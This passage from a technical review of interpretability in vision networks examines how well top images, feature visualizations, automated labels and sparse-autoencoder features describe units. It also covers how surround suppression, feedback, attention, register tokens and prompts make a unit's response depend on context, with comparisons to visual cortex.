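If top images explain a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using channels of InceptionV1, the network that contains the curve detectors. Participants saw reference images that drove a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs drove it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

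In the first experiment, ten participants answered correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 per cent of the time with photographs. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. Photographs also worked better in a second experiment with 23 participants, where experts and lay people did not differ significantly. With only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy was 73 per cent for a photograph and 64 per cent for a synthetic image. Weakly activating reference images also helped.

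Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the new images were photographs too, but Borowski and colleagues replied that such explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural images. The more serious limitation is that the researchers made the task as easy as possible by choosing the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's range, so 92 per cent is close to an upper bound.

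The same group then tested the claim that synthetic images are better at isolating causes. In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took photographs that drove an InceptionV1 channel strongly and covered part of each with a square 90 pixels wide. They made two copies of each photograph, placing the square where it reduced the activation most in one and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still drove the channel more strongly. Each of the five conditions had 50 crowd workers, and the paper's two first authors also did the task:

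| Reference images | Crowd workers correct | Two authors correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthetic images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have been right 63 per cent of the time. The square was a crude tool because its fixed size and shape could not match the part of the image that mattered most to each channel. Even so, the experiment does not support the idea that synthetic images are especially good at showing what causes a channel to respond.

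Newer networks are larger and more accurate than InceptionV1, and it seemed possible that their units would also be easier to understand, because a larger network might have enough units to give each feature its own. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine models with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks.

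With photographs as references, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model. The differences between models were small and mostly not significant, and participants did slightly worse on the newest designs than on InceptionV1. Photographs worked better than synthetic images for every model where the researchers compared the two. The researchers made no synthetic images for vision transformers because they considered no existing method sound enough.

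They also made the task harder for two of the models by keeping the same reference images but choosing new photographs that were less extreme. When the strong photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy with photographs as references dropped sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of photographs, so these results suggest that people learned about only a very small part of the unit's range.

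Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether this test was unfair because a unit might respond to one thing at its highest activations and to another at lower ones. They thought this unlikely because each unit's activations formed a single smooth distribution with no separate bump at the top. But responses to different things can overlap in strength and blend into one smooth curve, so the shape of the distribution does not rule this out.

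### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one unit that responds strongly to both doughnuts and carrots, and another that responds to people in some images and to brackets in others. The researchers found such cases by looking at the 50 samples that activated each unit most. The top nine alone might easily have shown only one of the two meanings.

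A unit's top images can leave out some of what it responds to at lower activations. Suppose that 50 of 50,000 photographs show snow and drive a unit to an activation of 10. Another 5,000, mostly of dogs, drive it to 2, and the rest leave it at zero. The top nine images will all show snow, and "responds to snow" will accurately describe the unit's strongest activations. But the snow photographs account for only 500 of its total activation of 10,500, or less than 5 per cent.

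Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the images that activated a unit less strongly were often very different from its top images, and that the top images alone were not enough to predict them reliably. The highest range of activation also accounted for only a very small percentage of a unit's causal effect. This suggests that weaker responses account for most of that effect and are not just noise around the unit's real meaning.

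Even when a unit seems easy to describe, its label may fit only the images that activate it most. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced an automatic way of labelling units, includes a check of the most interpretable units in two ResNet layers. The labels fitted the top 0.1 per cent of images well, but images drawn from the top 1 and 5 per cent were often only slightly related to them. This may be partly because the image set contained few examples of each concept. If only 60 photographs show a volcano, the top 500 can't all show one. The lower-ranked images still matter, because the unit responds to them too.

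Estimates of how common polysemantic units are depend on how much of each unit's activation range is examined. Mu and Andreas classed 31 per cent of units as polysemantic at their highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) describes a manual check of 128 units that divided each unit's full range into bands and labelled each band separately. About 85 per cent were polysemantic by this stricter test, which counted a unit as polysemantic unless the labels of all its bands were related. Some of the lower bands had labels such as "black or blue or grey", which suggest a weak response to common colours more than a second clear meaning.

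### Descriptions written by language models

A network can have many thousands of units, too many for people to describe by hand. Early automatic methods chose each unit's label from a fixed list of concepts, while newer ones use language models to write it. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* introduced Describe-and-Dissect, in which one model captions parts of a unit's top images and a language model condenses the captions into a label. This took about 39 seconds per unit. The paper lists the method's reliance on top images as a limitation, because images that activate the unit less strongly might change the description.

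The usual way to check a label has the same weakness, since it consists of asking people whether the label fits the top images. Suppose a unit responds only to Dalmatians. The label "animal" fits every top image, although most animals leave the unit inactive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, therefore measured how well a label matches a unit's activations over a whole dataset. They used the correlation

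ρ = average of (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐσ꜀)

where aᵢ is the unit's activation for image i and cᵢ is the probability that the image shows the labelled concept. The bars mark averages, and the σ's are standard deviations. The label "animal" would score badly here because of all the animals that do not activate the unit.

Asking people to check every image would have cost about $600 for one label of one unit. The researchers instead used SigLIP, an image-and-text model, to pick the images likely to affect the correlation most, then corrected for the uneven sampling. They also used a statistical method that allows for mistakes to combine the raters' answers, so they needed fewer ratings. The two steps cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720 for about the same accuracy. The researchers compared five labelling methods on 100 units from a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer,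 with 90 images per unit and two raters per image.

The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.19, and CLIP-Dissect had 0.16. The two methods based on language models, Describe-and-Dissect and an agent called MAIA, both had about 0.12, even though MAIA can generate and edit images to test its hypotheses. Oikarinen and colleagues thought Linear Explanations did best because it is the only method that chooses labels to fit the whole range of activation. They thought the language models often wrote labels that were too specific because these models focused on the highest activations.

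A correlation of 0.19 means that the label accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in a unit's activation. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the raters made mistakes on about 13 per cent of images and a label for one concept cannot predict how strongly a unit responds to each image that contains it. Linear Explanations can combine concepts, for example by describing a unit as three parts dog and two parts cat. In a cheaper test that used SigLIP instead of the raters, combining about two concepts per unit raised the average correlation for the vision transformer only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.35.

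A label for a unit can score almost perfectly on one test and poorly on another. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose a concept for a unit and an image generator to draw five pictures of that concept. They measured how strongly the pictures drove the unit, gave the score to the language model and asked for a better concept, usually repeating this ten times. For one unit, the starting labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the process arrived at "weightlifting".

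The method averaged 0.95 and CLIP-Dissect 0.84 on a benchmark that compares generated pictures of the labelled concept with control images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over a whole dataset of photographs, the correlation between a unit's activation and the match between image and label averaged only 0.047. This was still the best of the four methods tested, and Zaigrajew and colleagues took it as evidence that their labels describe the full range of activation, but a correlation this low is weak support. The high benchmark score shows that pictures of the concept activate the unit, but most of the images that activate it could still show something else.

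The size of these correlations depends on the method used to compute them. On the same layer of ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.15 in the automated test by Oikarinen and colleagues and 0.07 in the one by Zaigrajew and colleagues. Comparisons within each study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between them. *LINE* also describes a more direct check, in which an image editor removed the labelled object from a photograph. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching unit's activation almost to zero. Sometimes the editor left the object in place or damaged the rest of the picture, which made a failed test hard to interpret.

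Researchers have begun to describe cells in the brain in the same way. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) reports short verbal descriptions of what activates and what suppresses cells in areas V1 and V4 of macaques. The method combines image generators with "digital twins", models that predict the responses of recorded cells. In V4, images generated from the activating descriptions drove 96 per cent of cells above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and images generated from the suppressing descriptions drove 98 per cent below the 5th percentile. Random images passed these thresholds for only about 10 per cent of cells. This is strong evidence that the descriptions capture both ends of a cell's range, whereas top images alone show only the activating end. The test does not show how well the descriptions predict the responses in between.

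### From units to directions

Poor descriptions may also suggest that single units are the wrong thing to describe. A network may represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across several units, an idea called superposition. Each pattern is a direction in activation space, where each unit has its own axis.

Two units can represent three objects in superposition. Suppose a carrot produces the activations (1, 0), a lamp (0, 1) and a doughnut (0.7, 0.7). The first unit responds to carrots and doughnuts, and the second to lamps and doughnuts, so both are polysemantic. Their joint activations distinguish the three objects as long as only one is present. A carrot and a lamp together produce (1, 1), which could be mistaken for a strong response to a doughnut. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

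A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions, as Gorton did for the missing curve detectors. It takes the activity of a layer, a list of numbers e, and computes a longer list of feature activations z. From these it tries to reconstruct e:

z = max(0, W₁(e − b) + c)

ê = W₂z + b

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and b and c are learned constants. In the basic version, training adjusts them over many images to minimise

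‖e − ê‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero for any one image. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the others to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. The objective does not measure meaning, so a feature can help with reconstruction without corresponding to anything a person would recognise.

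Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found evidence that directions are easier to interpret than units. They scored each unit or direction by how similar its five top images were to one another, using a measure of visual similarity in place of human judges. In an early layer of a ResNet-50, directions found by grouping similar patterns of activity scored higher than single units and the features of a small sparse autoencoder. They then simulated the harder version of the human prediction task. Accuracy fell for both units and directions as the test images became less extreme, but it remained higher for directions.

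Later results for sparse autoencoders have been mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a score for monosemanticity (having a single meaning), based on image similarity, and its features scored between about 0.1 and 0.6. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, applied the same score to features trained on image patches instead of whole images, and none scored above 0.11 on average.

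Chiaburu and colleagues also tested verbal descriptions. They divided each feature's ten top images into sixteen squares and had a model write a caption for every square. From the captions and activations for five of the images, a language model inferred what the feature responds to. It then used this description to predict the activations for the other five and for five random images. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. The researchers repeated this for three kinds of autoencoder, each trained on the output of three networks for three sets of images:

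| Autoencoder | Share of features active | Variation in the layer reconstructed | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | about 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| Keeps only the largest activations | about 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Picks features one at a time | about 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

All three autoencoders reconstructed the layer well, but their features were still not easy to describe. The description score did not correlate strongly with the image-similarity score or with any of the usual measures of an autoencoder's quality. Some of the low scores may come from the autoencoders, since one with half its features active is not very sparse, or from the captions, which lose visual detail. However, half the test images came from the feature's top ten, so the scores are little guide to the middle of its range.

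In a survey, 16 people did the same task for two features, which responded to branches and water. The language model scored higher than the average person on both. Its scores for individual images correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62, but with only 14 images, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoder features with concepts that people had marked in the images. They tested the matches by changing specific attributes to see whether the matching features responded. Autoencoders with more features sometimes did worse on this test, so adding features is not a reliable way to separate meanings.

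Researchers usually describe a feature, like a unit, by looking at its top images. The automatic method in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) writes its description from at most five top samples. It tests the description on other strongly activating samples and on random ones, which again leaves out the middle of the activation range. *DUNE* (2026) describes a way to split polysemantic units into separate meanings, and it too begins by collecting each unit's strongest activations. A larger sample of these can reveal more meanings but will still miss any that appear only at low activations.

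Oikarinen and colleagues suggested that language models might describe sparse autoencoder features better than they describe units, because top images are more informative about something with a single meaning. Whether a given feature has a single meaning has to be tested, however, and its top images cannot settle it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Stevens and colleagues that recommends changing a feature's activation directly as well as looking at its top images.

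## When a unit's response depends on the rest of the image and network

Tests with bars, gratings and top images show how a unit responds under the conditions of the test. The same local pattern may produce a different response in another image, even though the weights have not changed. In an ordinary convolutional network, the wiring shows exactly what could cause this difference. The wiring rules out very few possible causes in a vision transformer, and even fewer in a network with feedback.

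### A fixed function of the pixels in the field

Take a network with only convolution, rectification and pooling. A first-layer unit applies a fixed formula to the pixels under its filter. A second-layer unit applies a fixed formula to a few first-layer units. Substituting the first formula into the second gives a fixed formula for the second-layer unit in terms of pixels. The same substitution works for every later layer, so the response of any unit is

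r = F(x)

where x is the list of pixels in the unit's theoretical receptive field and F depends only on the weights.

Changing a pixel outside the field therefore does not change the response. Other units in the same layer and units in later layers cannot affect it, because they do not appear in F. The previous image has no effect either. Units in earlier layers do affect the response, because the network uses them to compute F, but x and the weights determine their values too.

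This guarantee is strong in early layers but weak in deep ones, where the theoretical field is so large that x contains most of what a person would call the context of a small pattern.

Padding is one of several common components that change the argument. It leaves F fixed for each unit but makes it differ between units in a channel. If the padding is black, a unit that detects the edges of bright areas may respond at the border of a bright photograph, even though the photograph shows no edge there.

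Some forms of normalisation let units in the same layer affect one another. The original AlexNet divides a unit's output by a term that grows with the squared outputs of neighbouring channels at the same position, much as in Heeger's formula for cortical cells. Those channels have the same theoretical receptive field, so the division adds no new pixels to it. Other networks normalise across positions by subtracting the layer's mean activity for the current image and dividing by the standard deviation, which lets every pixel affect every unit in the layer.

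Squeeze-and-excitation gates also bring in the whole image. The network averages each channel over all positions and passes the averages through a small set of learned weights, which gives one number between 0 and 1 for each channel. It then multiplies the channel by that number:

new response = g × old response

where g, the gate, is the same at every position in the channel. Global response normalisation works in a similar way, but the factor comes from the channel's overall strength across the image divided by the average strength of all channels.

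A gate scales its channel's output without changing which patterns the channel responds to most strongly, but it can change which patterns a unit in the next layer responds to most strongly. Suppose that unit adds the outputs of two channels, one for vertical lines and one for horizontal lines. If the gates are 0.9 and 0.3 in a street scene, the unit responds three times as strongly to a vertical line as to a horizontal one. If they are 0.3 and 0.9 in a picture of the sea, the unit responds more strongly to horizontal lines, even though its weights haven't changed.

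### Context inside the field

Even without gates or normalisation, one part of the field can change the response to another. Suppose a unit computes

r = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

where h₁ is 1 if there is a bar in the centre of the field and h₂ is 1 if there is a bar beside it.

| Image | h₁ | h₂ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre bar alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flanking bar alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both bars | 1 | 1 | 0 |

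A map made by showing one bar at a time will include the centre but miss the flank, even though a bar on the flank abolishes the unit's response to a bar in the centre. The flank meets the physiologists' definition of a surround. A gradient map made while the centre bar is present would show the flank's negative influence, unless the method discards negative gradients.

This unit subtracts, whereas Heeger's formula divides, and the two operations affect a tuning curve differently. Suppose the centre drives a unit to 1, 0.6 and 0.2 as a bar tilts away from the preferred orientation. A flank that divides the response by two gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which is the same curve at half the height. A flank that subtracts 0.4 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which leaves the preferred orientation unchanged but makes the unit more selective.

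### Surround suppression in trained convolutional networks

Pan, DeForge and Schwartz (2023), in *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity*, looked for such effects in an AlexNet and a VGG16 that they trained on ImageNet. Their AlexNet had no normalisation across channels, so any suppression had to come from the ordinary weights and rectification.

For the central unit of each channel, they searched for the best grating among 12 orientations and 24 stripe widths, then widened it step by step. They defined the centre as the smallest patch that gave at least 95 per cent of the peak response. The surround ran from just outside this patch to the limit of the theoretical field.

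They then kept the centre at the unit's preferred orientation and rotated the stripes around it. In most layers, the average response was weakest when the surround matched the centre's orientation, as in V1. Surrounds with a different orientation suppressed the response less, and in some layers of VGG16 they strengthened it. In an untrained network the orientation of the surround made no difference, so this pattern came from training. Suppression was generally stronger in later layers.

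Pan and colleagues' averages exclude units with a very small or very large centre and units whose responses barely changed with orientation. About half the units in most layers remained, and many of these had noisy curves. Some had two preferred orientations, and surrounds at either orientation suppressed them. In others, the surround evoked a response by itself, so they had no clear boundary between centre and surround.

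To study patterns more complex than gratings, the researchers extended feature visualization. They optimised the centre to drive the unit as strongly as possible, then kept it fixed and optimised the surround to reduce the response. The most suppressive surround usually resembled the centre in colour, stripe width or pattern. If the centre contained a swirl, for example, the surround often contained several swirls. The resemblance was weaker when the surround contained object-like shapes.

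The most suppressive surround also depended on what was in the centre. From the sixth layer of VGG16 on, the most suppressive surround turned, on average, with the centre grating when Pan and colleagues rotated it away from the unit's preferred orientation. Many units showed the same effect when they swapped the colours of the centre. Both effects were weaker in AlexNet, which has fewer layers.

Pan and colleagues explained this with a simple two-layer model. Unit 1 responds to pattern A, and unit 2 to pattern B. Each receives an input of 1 if its pattern is in the centre and −0.8 if its pattern is in the surround, and outputs zero if the total is negative. An output unit adds the two responses, giving unit 1 more weight. With weights of 1 and 0.5, it responds as follows:

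| Centre | No surround | Surround A | Surround B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The output unit prefers A, but when B is in the centre, only a surround of B suppresses it. A surround of A would push unit 1 below zero, and rectification discards that extra suppression. A note that "pattern A in the surround suppresses this unit" would therefore be true when A is in the centre and false when B is.

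In most of the networks' layers, as in V2, noise in the surround suppressed units more than natural texture did. A rule based only on similarity between centre and surround would not predict this difference.

Other findings did not match cortex. In V1, surround patches in line with the centre's stripes suppress a cell most, but in the networks the position of the patches made little difference. V1 cells also sum light over a larger area at low contrast, but Pan and colleagues found a significant shift of this kind in only one layer of VGG16. This is unsurprising, because in a network with only weights, rectification and max pooling, halving the contrast around a grey level of zero halves every response, so the best patch size cannot change. Real networks also add constants, which make a shift possible but don't favour one direction.

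A further test supported a subtractive account of surround suppression more than a divisive one, especially in early layers, although subtraction alone did not fit the results. In marmoset V1, division fitted most cells better. Trained convolutional networks show a form of surround suppression, but they probably produce it differently from V1, and it may change a unit's selectivity in ways that division would not.

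### Networks with feedback

Some networks have connections that run backwards as well as forwards. In *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties*, Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2018) trained one such network, PredNet, to predict the next frame of video from a car-mounted camera. In each layer, one group of units predicts the input, and a group of error units responds to the difference between the prediction and the actual input. The errors pass forwards, while the layer above influences the predictions through feedback.

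Researchers found the preferred orientation of units in the layer they compared with V1, then showed bars of increasing length. The average response of the error units rose and then fell as the bars grew longer. When the researchers set the feedback weights from the next layer to zero, this suppression by longer bars fell by a median of 16 per cent in the error units and 33 per cent in the units whose activity the layer tries to predict. The units that produce the predictions had shown little suppression, and their change was not significant. Feedback therefore caused part of the suppression, and the network's other connections caused the rest.

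Feedback can also bring in information from outside the area that a unit's forward connections cover. Lotter and colleagues showed PredNet four discs that suddenly changed into a figure in which people perceive a square with no drawn edges. The figure was larger than the forward receptive fields of the units in this layer but smaller than those in the next. On average, the error units responded more to the illusory square than to similar control figures, and their response peaked one time step after the next layer's. Feedback would produce this order, but the order doesn't prove that feedback was the cause, because neighbouring units in PredNet also influence one another over time.

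Unlike units in an ordinary image network, units in PredNet also respond differently depending on earlier images. Lotter and colleagues trained PredNet repeatedly on five pairs of images. Units in every layer then responded more strongly when the second image differed from the one the network had learned to predict from the first. A map made from single, unrelated images would not show this dependence.

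*Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos* reports that some units in PredNet respond to a border differently depending on which side of it the object is on, as physiologists have found in V2 and V4. Nobody had trained the network to separate objects from backgrounds. The description "responds to a vertical edge here" is incomplete for such a unit, because the same edge can produce a strong or a weak response depending on the shape it belongs to.

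Klavinskis-Whiting, King and Harper (2026), in *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model*, tested the role of feedback in more detail. Their network has three groups of units. The first learns to predict the next frame of a natural film, and each of the others learns to predict the activity of the group below. They measured suppression in the first group with gratings of increasing size. Their suppression index, which is higher when large gratings suppress a unit more, had a median of 51.6 with feedback and 19.8 without.

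Removing feedback also enlarged the units' measured receptive fields and weakened their responses to stimuli inside those fields. Nurminen and colleagues had found both effects in marmosets when they silenced the fibres from V2 to V1. However, responses to stimuli that reached into the near surround rose in the marmosets but fell in the network.

The effect of feedback on a unit's preferences depended on the stimulus. For single moving gratings, removing feedback changed the preferred direction by only 6.6 degrees on average. Plaids are two overlaid gratings that move in different directions but look to people like one pattern moving in a third. Without feedback, some units that had followed the direction of the whole plaid followed the separate gratings instead. Tests with single gratings alone would have suggested that these units' preferences hardly depended on feedback.

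A version of the network with only forward connections had a mean suppression index of 7.3, compared with 55.1 for the full network and 37.2 for mouse V1. But suppression does not require feedback. Pan and colleagues found it clearly in convolutional networks without feedback, which were deeper and had learned to classify photographs. What a network learns also affects suppression, even when the wiring is the same. Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues trained another network with feedback to reproduce its input instead of predicting the next frame. Its mean index was 84.8, and its units responded only very weakly once feedback was removed.

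### Attention and distant patches

A vision transformer can bring in distant context without feedback. Its attention weights come from scores. If sᵢⱼ is the score from comparing the query of token i with the key of token j, the weight is

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))

Suppose an image has three patches, and the first patch's attention scores are 2 for itself and 0 for each of the others. Since exp(2) is about 7.4 and exp(0) is 1, the first patch's weight on itself is 7.4 / (7.4 + 1 + 1), or 0.79. Now suppose the first patch stays the same, but the third patch, on the far side of the image, changes so that its score rises to 3. Since exp(3) is about 20.1, the first patch's weight on itself falls to 7.4 / (7.4 + 1 + 20.1), or 0.26, and its weight on the third patch rises to 0.71.

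The effect on the first token depends on the third token's value. If this value is close to zero, the rest of the sum shrinks to about a third of its former size but keeps its proportions, much as in Heeger's normalisation. If it is large, content from the far side of the image enters the first token, and units that take this token as input may respond to something outside their patch. The patch's own content does not disappear in one step, though, because attention only adds to the token.

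A transformer unit's response is still a fixed function F(x), but x is the whole image, so distant pixels can change the response.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification*, used attention to model context effects in cortex. They recorded 601 V1 cells in two awake macaques viewing tens of thousands of photographs, and trained models to predict the responses. One model received only the middle 13 by 13 pixels of a 50-by-50 image. Others also used the surrounding pixels, through attention, further convolutions or a final layer connected to every position.

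The middle of the image was most important for predicting a cell's responses overall, but the surroundings were essential for predicting the strongest 1 per cent. Attention alone improved the overall fit if the researchers trained the local part of the model first, but without the final layer it did not predict the strongest responses well. This is a reason for caution about top images, because they are the ones that produce the strongest responses, where the surroundings mattered most in these cells.

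### Patches that stop describing themselves

In some vision transformers, a few tokens lose much of the information about their own patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, identified these tokens by their norm, the square root of the sum of a token's squared entries. In the largest version of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, most tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37 per cent had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. They occurred mostly in patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background.

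The researchers trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what the tokens contained. One classifier predicted where in the image the token's patch had been, and others predicted what the whole image showed. The last column gives results for the extra token that the network uses to represent the whole image.

| Test | Ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens | Extra image token |
|---|---|---|---|
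| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch. A token from an empty piece of sky might therefore contain more information about the type of aircraft elsewhere in the picture than about the sky itself. The advantage of high-norm tokens in classifying the image was small for ImageNet categories and very large for aircraft and cars. These tests show what information a linear classifier can extract from the tokens, but not whether the network uses it.

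Darcet and colleagues proposed that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. To test this, they trained networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that did not correspond to any patch. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and on most tasks the networks performed about as well as those without registers or slightly better. This supports the idea that the network needs tokens to store such information and uses patch tokens when no others are available.

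Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, reproduced the main results for the largest DINOv2 model. They also found high-norm tokens in some smaller models, but not in the smallest DINOv2. Patches that attracted a lot of attention did not always have a high norm, so the two are not interchangeable.

Swin and PVT, which process the image at several scales, behaved differently. In a small Swin model, high-norm tokens were slightly better than ordinary ones for reconstructing pixels. In a PVT model, the position of high-norm tokens could be predicted perfectly from the tokens themselves, but they were worse for classifying the image. High norm is therefore a warning sign in plain vision transformers, but what it indicates has to be tested again for each design.

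Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced high-norm tokens to a small number of units. In OpenCLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the tokens appeared after the sixth layer. Across 1,000 images, fewer than ten units in that layer were consistently very active where these tokens appeared. The researchers chose ten such units from the early layers and called them register neurons.

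They tested whether these units determined where high-norm tokens appeared. For each unit, they copied its highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm moved to the chosen patch, along with the attention it attracted. They could arrange the high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart. Changing randomly chosen units had little effect. They could also move the high norm to an extra token outside the image, without retraining or lowering accuracy on ImageNet.

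Register neurons are hard to describe by local image content. They are active at only a few background patches, where they help create a store for information from the whole image. Their top patches would mostly show plain background, so "responds to plain background" would look like a good label, even though they are inactive at most such patches. Jiang and colleagues pointed out that most researchers studying single units look for features of the input or output and so neglect functions like this one.

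### Identical patches in a shifted crop

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the same patch produces the same activity when its surroundings change slightly. They cut two overlapping squares from each image, one shifted down and to the right by exactly one patch, so most patches appeared in both squares with identical pixels. The squares differed in a strip of patches at the edges and in the position code each shared patch received.

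In three versions of CLIP, the network on which OpenCLIP is based, high-norm tokens often appeared at different patches in the two squares. Ro and colleagues measured how far attention would have to move for the two maps to match. In the smallest model, the average was 5.4 patches for attention to high-norm tokens and 2.5 for attention to the others, and the gap was wider in the two larger models.

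In the same test on sparse autoencoder features, using the five images that activated each feature most, most features responded at the same image content in both squares. A smaller group shifted to other places, and these features were active mainly on high-norm tokens. In the smallest model, their average activation was 83 on high-norm tokens and less than 2 on the rest. Replacing units with features therefore helps separate features that have a stable local description from those that don't, but it does not remove the dependence on context.

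Ro and colleagues attributed the movement to context, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the new edge patches from that of the changed position codes. The comparison of distances may also exaggerate the difference, since a map with few high-norm tokens can change greatly when one of them moves. The result still shows that a patch's content does not alone determine whether its token will have a high norm.

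*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes two kinds of attention sink, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention. The first kind has a value close to zero, which lets a head do almost nothing. The second adds much the same update to every patch. Setting the sinks' values to zero barely changed the final patch tokens for the first kind but changed them substantially for the second. Replacing a value of the first kind with one from another image also made little difference. But removing attention to such a sink did disrupt the patches, because the head then had to shift that attention to other tokens. As in the example with three patches, a token can affect the patches by taking up attention even if it contributes almost no content.

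### Questions and prompts

A vision-language model usually has an image network that turns the picture into tokens, followed by a language model that processes these tokens together with the words of a question about the picture. If the image network receives no text, the question cannot affect how its units respond. In visual cortex, however, a cell's response changes when the animal attends to something.

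The same is often true inside the language model. Most language models use causal attention, in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out that image tokens therefore cannot benefit from words that come later in the prompt. The image usually comes first, and *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) treats the keys and values of the image tokens as purely visual because the text cannot affect them.

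*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports a test in the model Qwen3-VL-8B that swapped one prompt for another of the same length and compared the activations of the image tokens. When the image came before the prompt, the activations were identical. When the prompt came first, the largest change in any activation value was 155.7. The prompt can therefore change the activity of image units when it precedes the image, but the size of the largest change does not show whether those units came to respond to different things.

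*From Vision to Language* (2026) describes the same obstacle in a study of video models. To measure how text affects visual tokens, the researchers had to put the text before the video, and they warned that this unusual order may have influenced the results. There is clear evidence that a prompt can change the activity of image tokens, but little evidence about whether it changes what an image unit responds to in normal use. In the usual order, neither the question nor the answer can change the image tokens, because both come after them. The question instead affects what later tokens take from the unchanged image representation.

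### How this compares with feedback in cortex

The table shows what can change a unit's or cell's response to a local pattern while the connections stay fixed:

| System | Distant parts of the image | Earlier images | Later stages of processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | Only inside the theoretical field | No | No |
| Convolutional network with global gates | Yes | No | No |
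| Vision transformer | Yes | No | No |
| PredNet and similar networks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| V1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Like cortex, vision transformers and gated convolutional networks are sensitive to the wider image, but their sensitivity comes from forward connections. The experiment by Nurminen and colleagues can't be repeated in them because they have no connections from later to earlier layers to switch off. Among the artificial networks discussed here, only those with feedback allow a similar test.

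In cortex, the effects of feedback also spread through local connections. The fibres from V2 do not end in the middle layer of V1, yet when Nurminen and colleagues silenced them, the average receptive field in that layer grew from 1.31 to 2.26 degrees, so the change must have reached those cells through other cells.

Pan and colleagues pointed out that a recurrent network can be "unrolled" into a feedforward one with a separate layer for each moment in time. A deep feedforward network could therefore carry out a computation that cortex performs through feedback. But the unrolled network would represent one cortical cell by a series of units. A V1 cell might respond first to a bar in its receptive field and a little later to the figure the bar belongs to. In the unrolled network, an early unit would respond to the bar and a later unit to the figure, and each could be described accurately on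 its own. An accurate description of the cell would also have to include when each response occurred.

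## Do descriptions survive when the network itself is changed?

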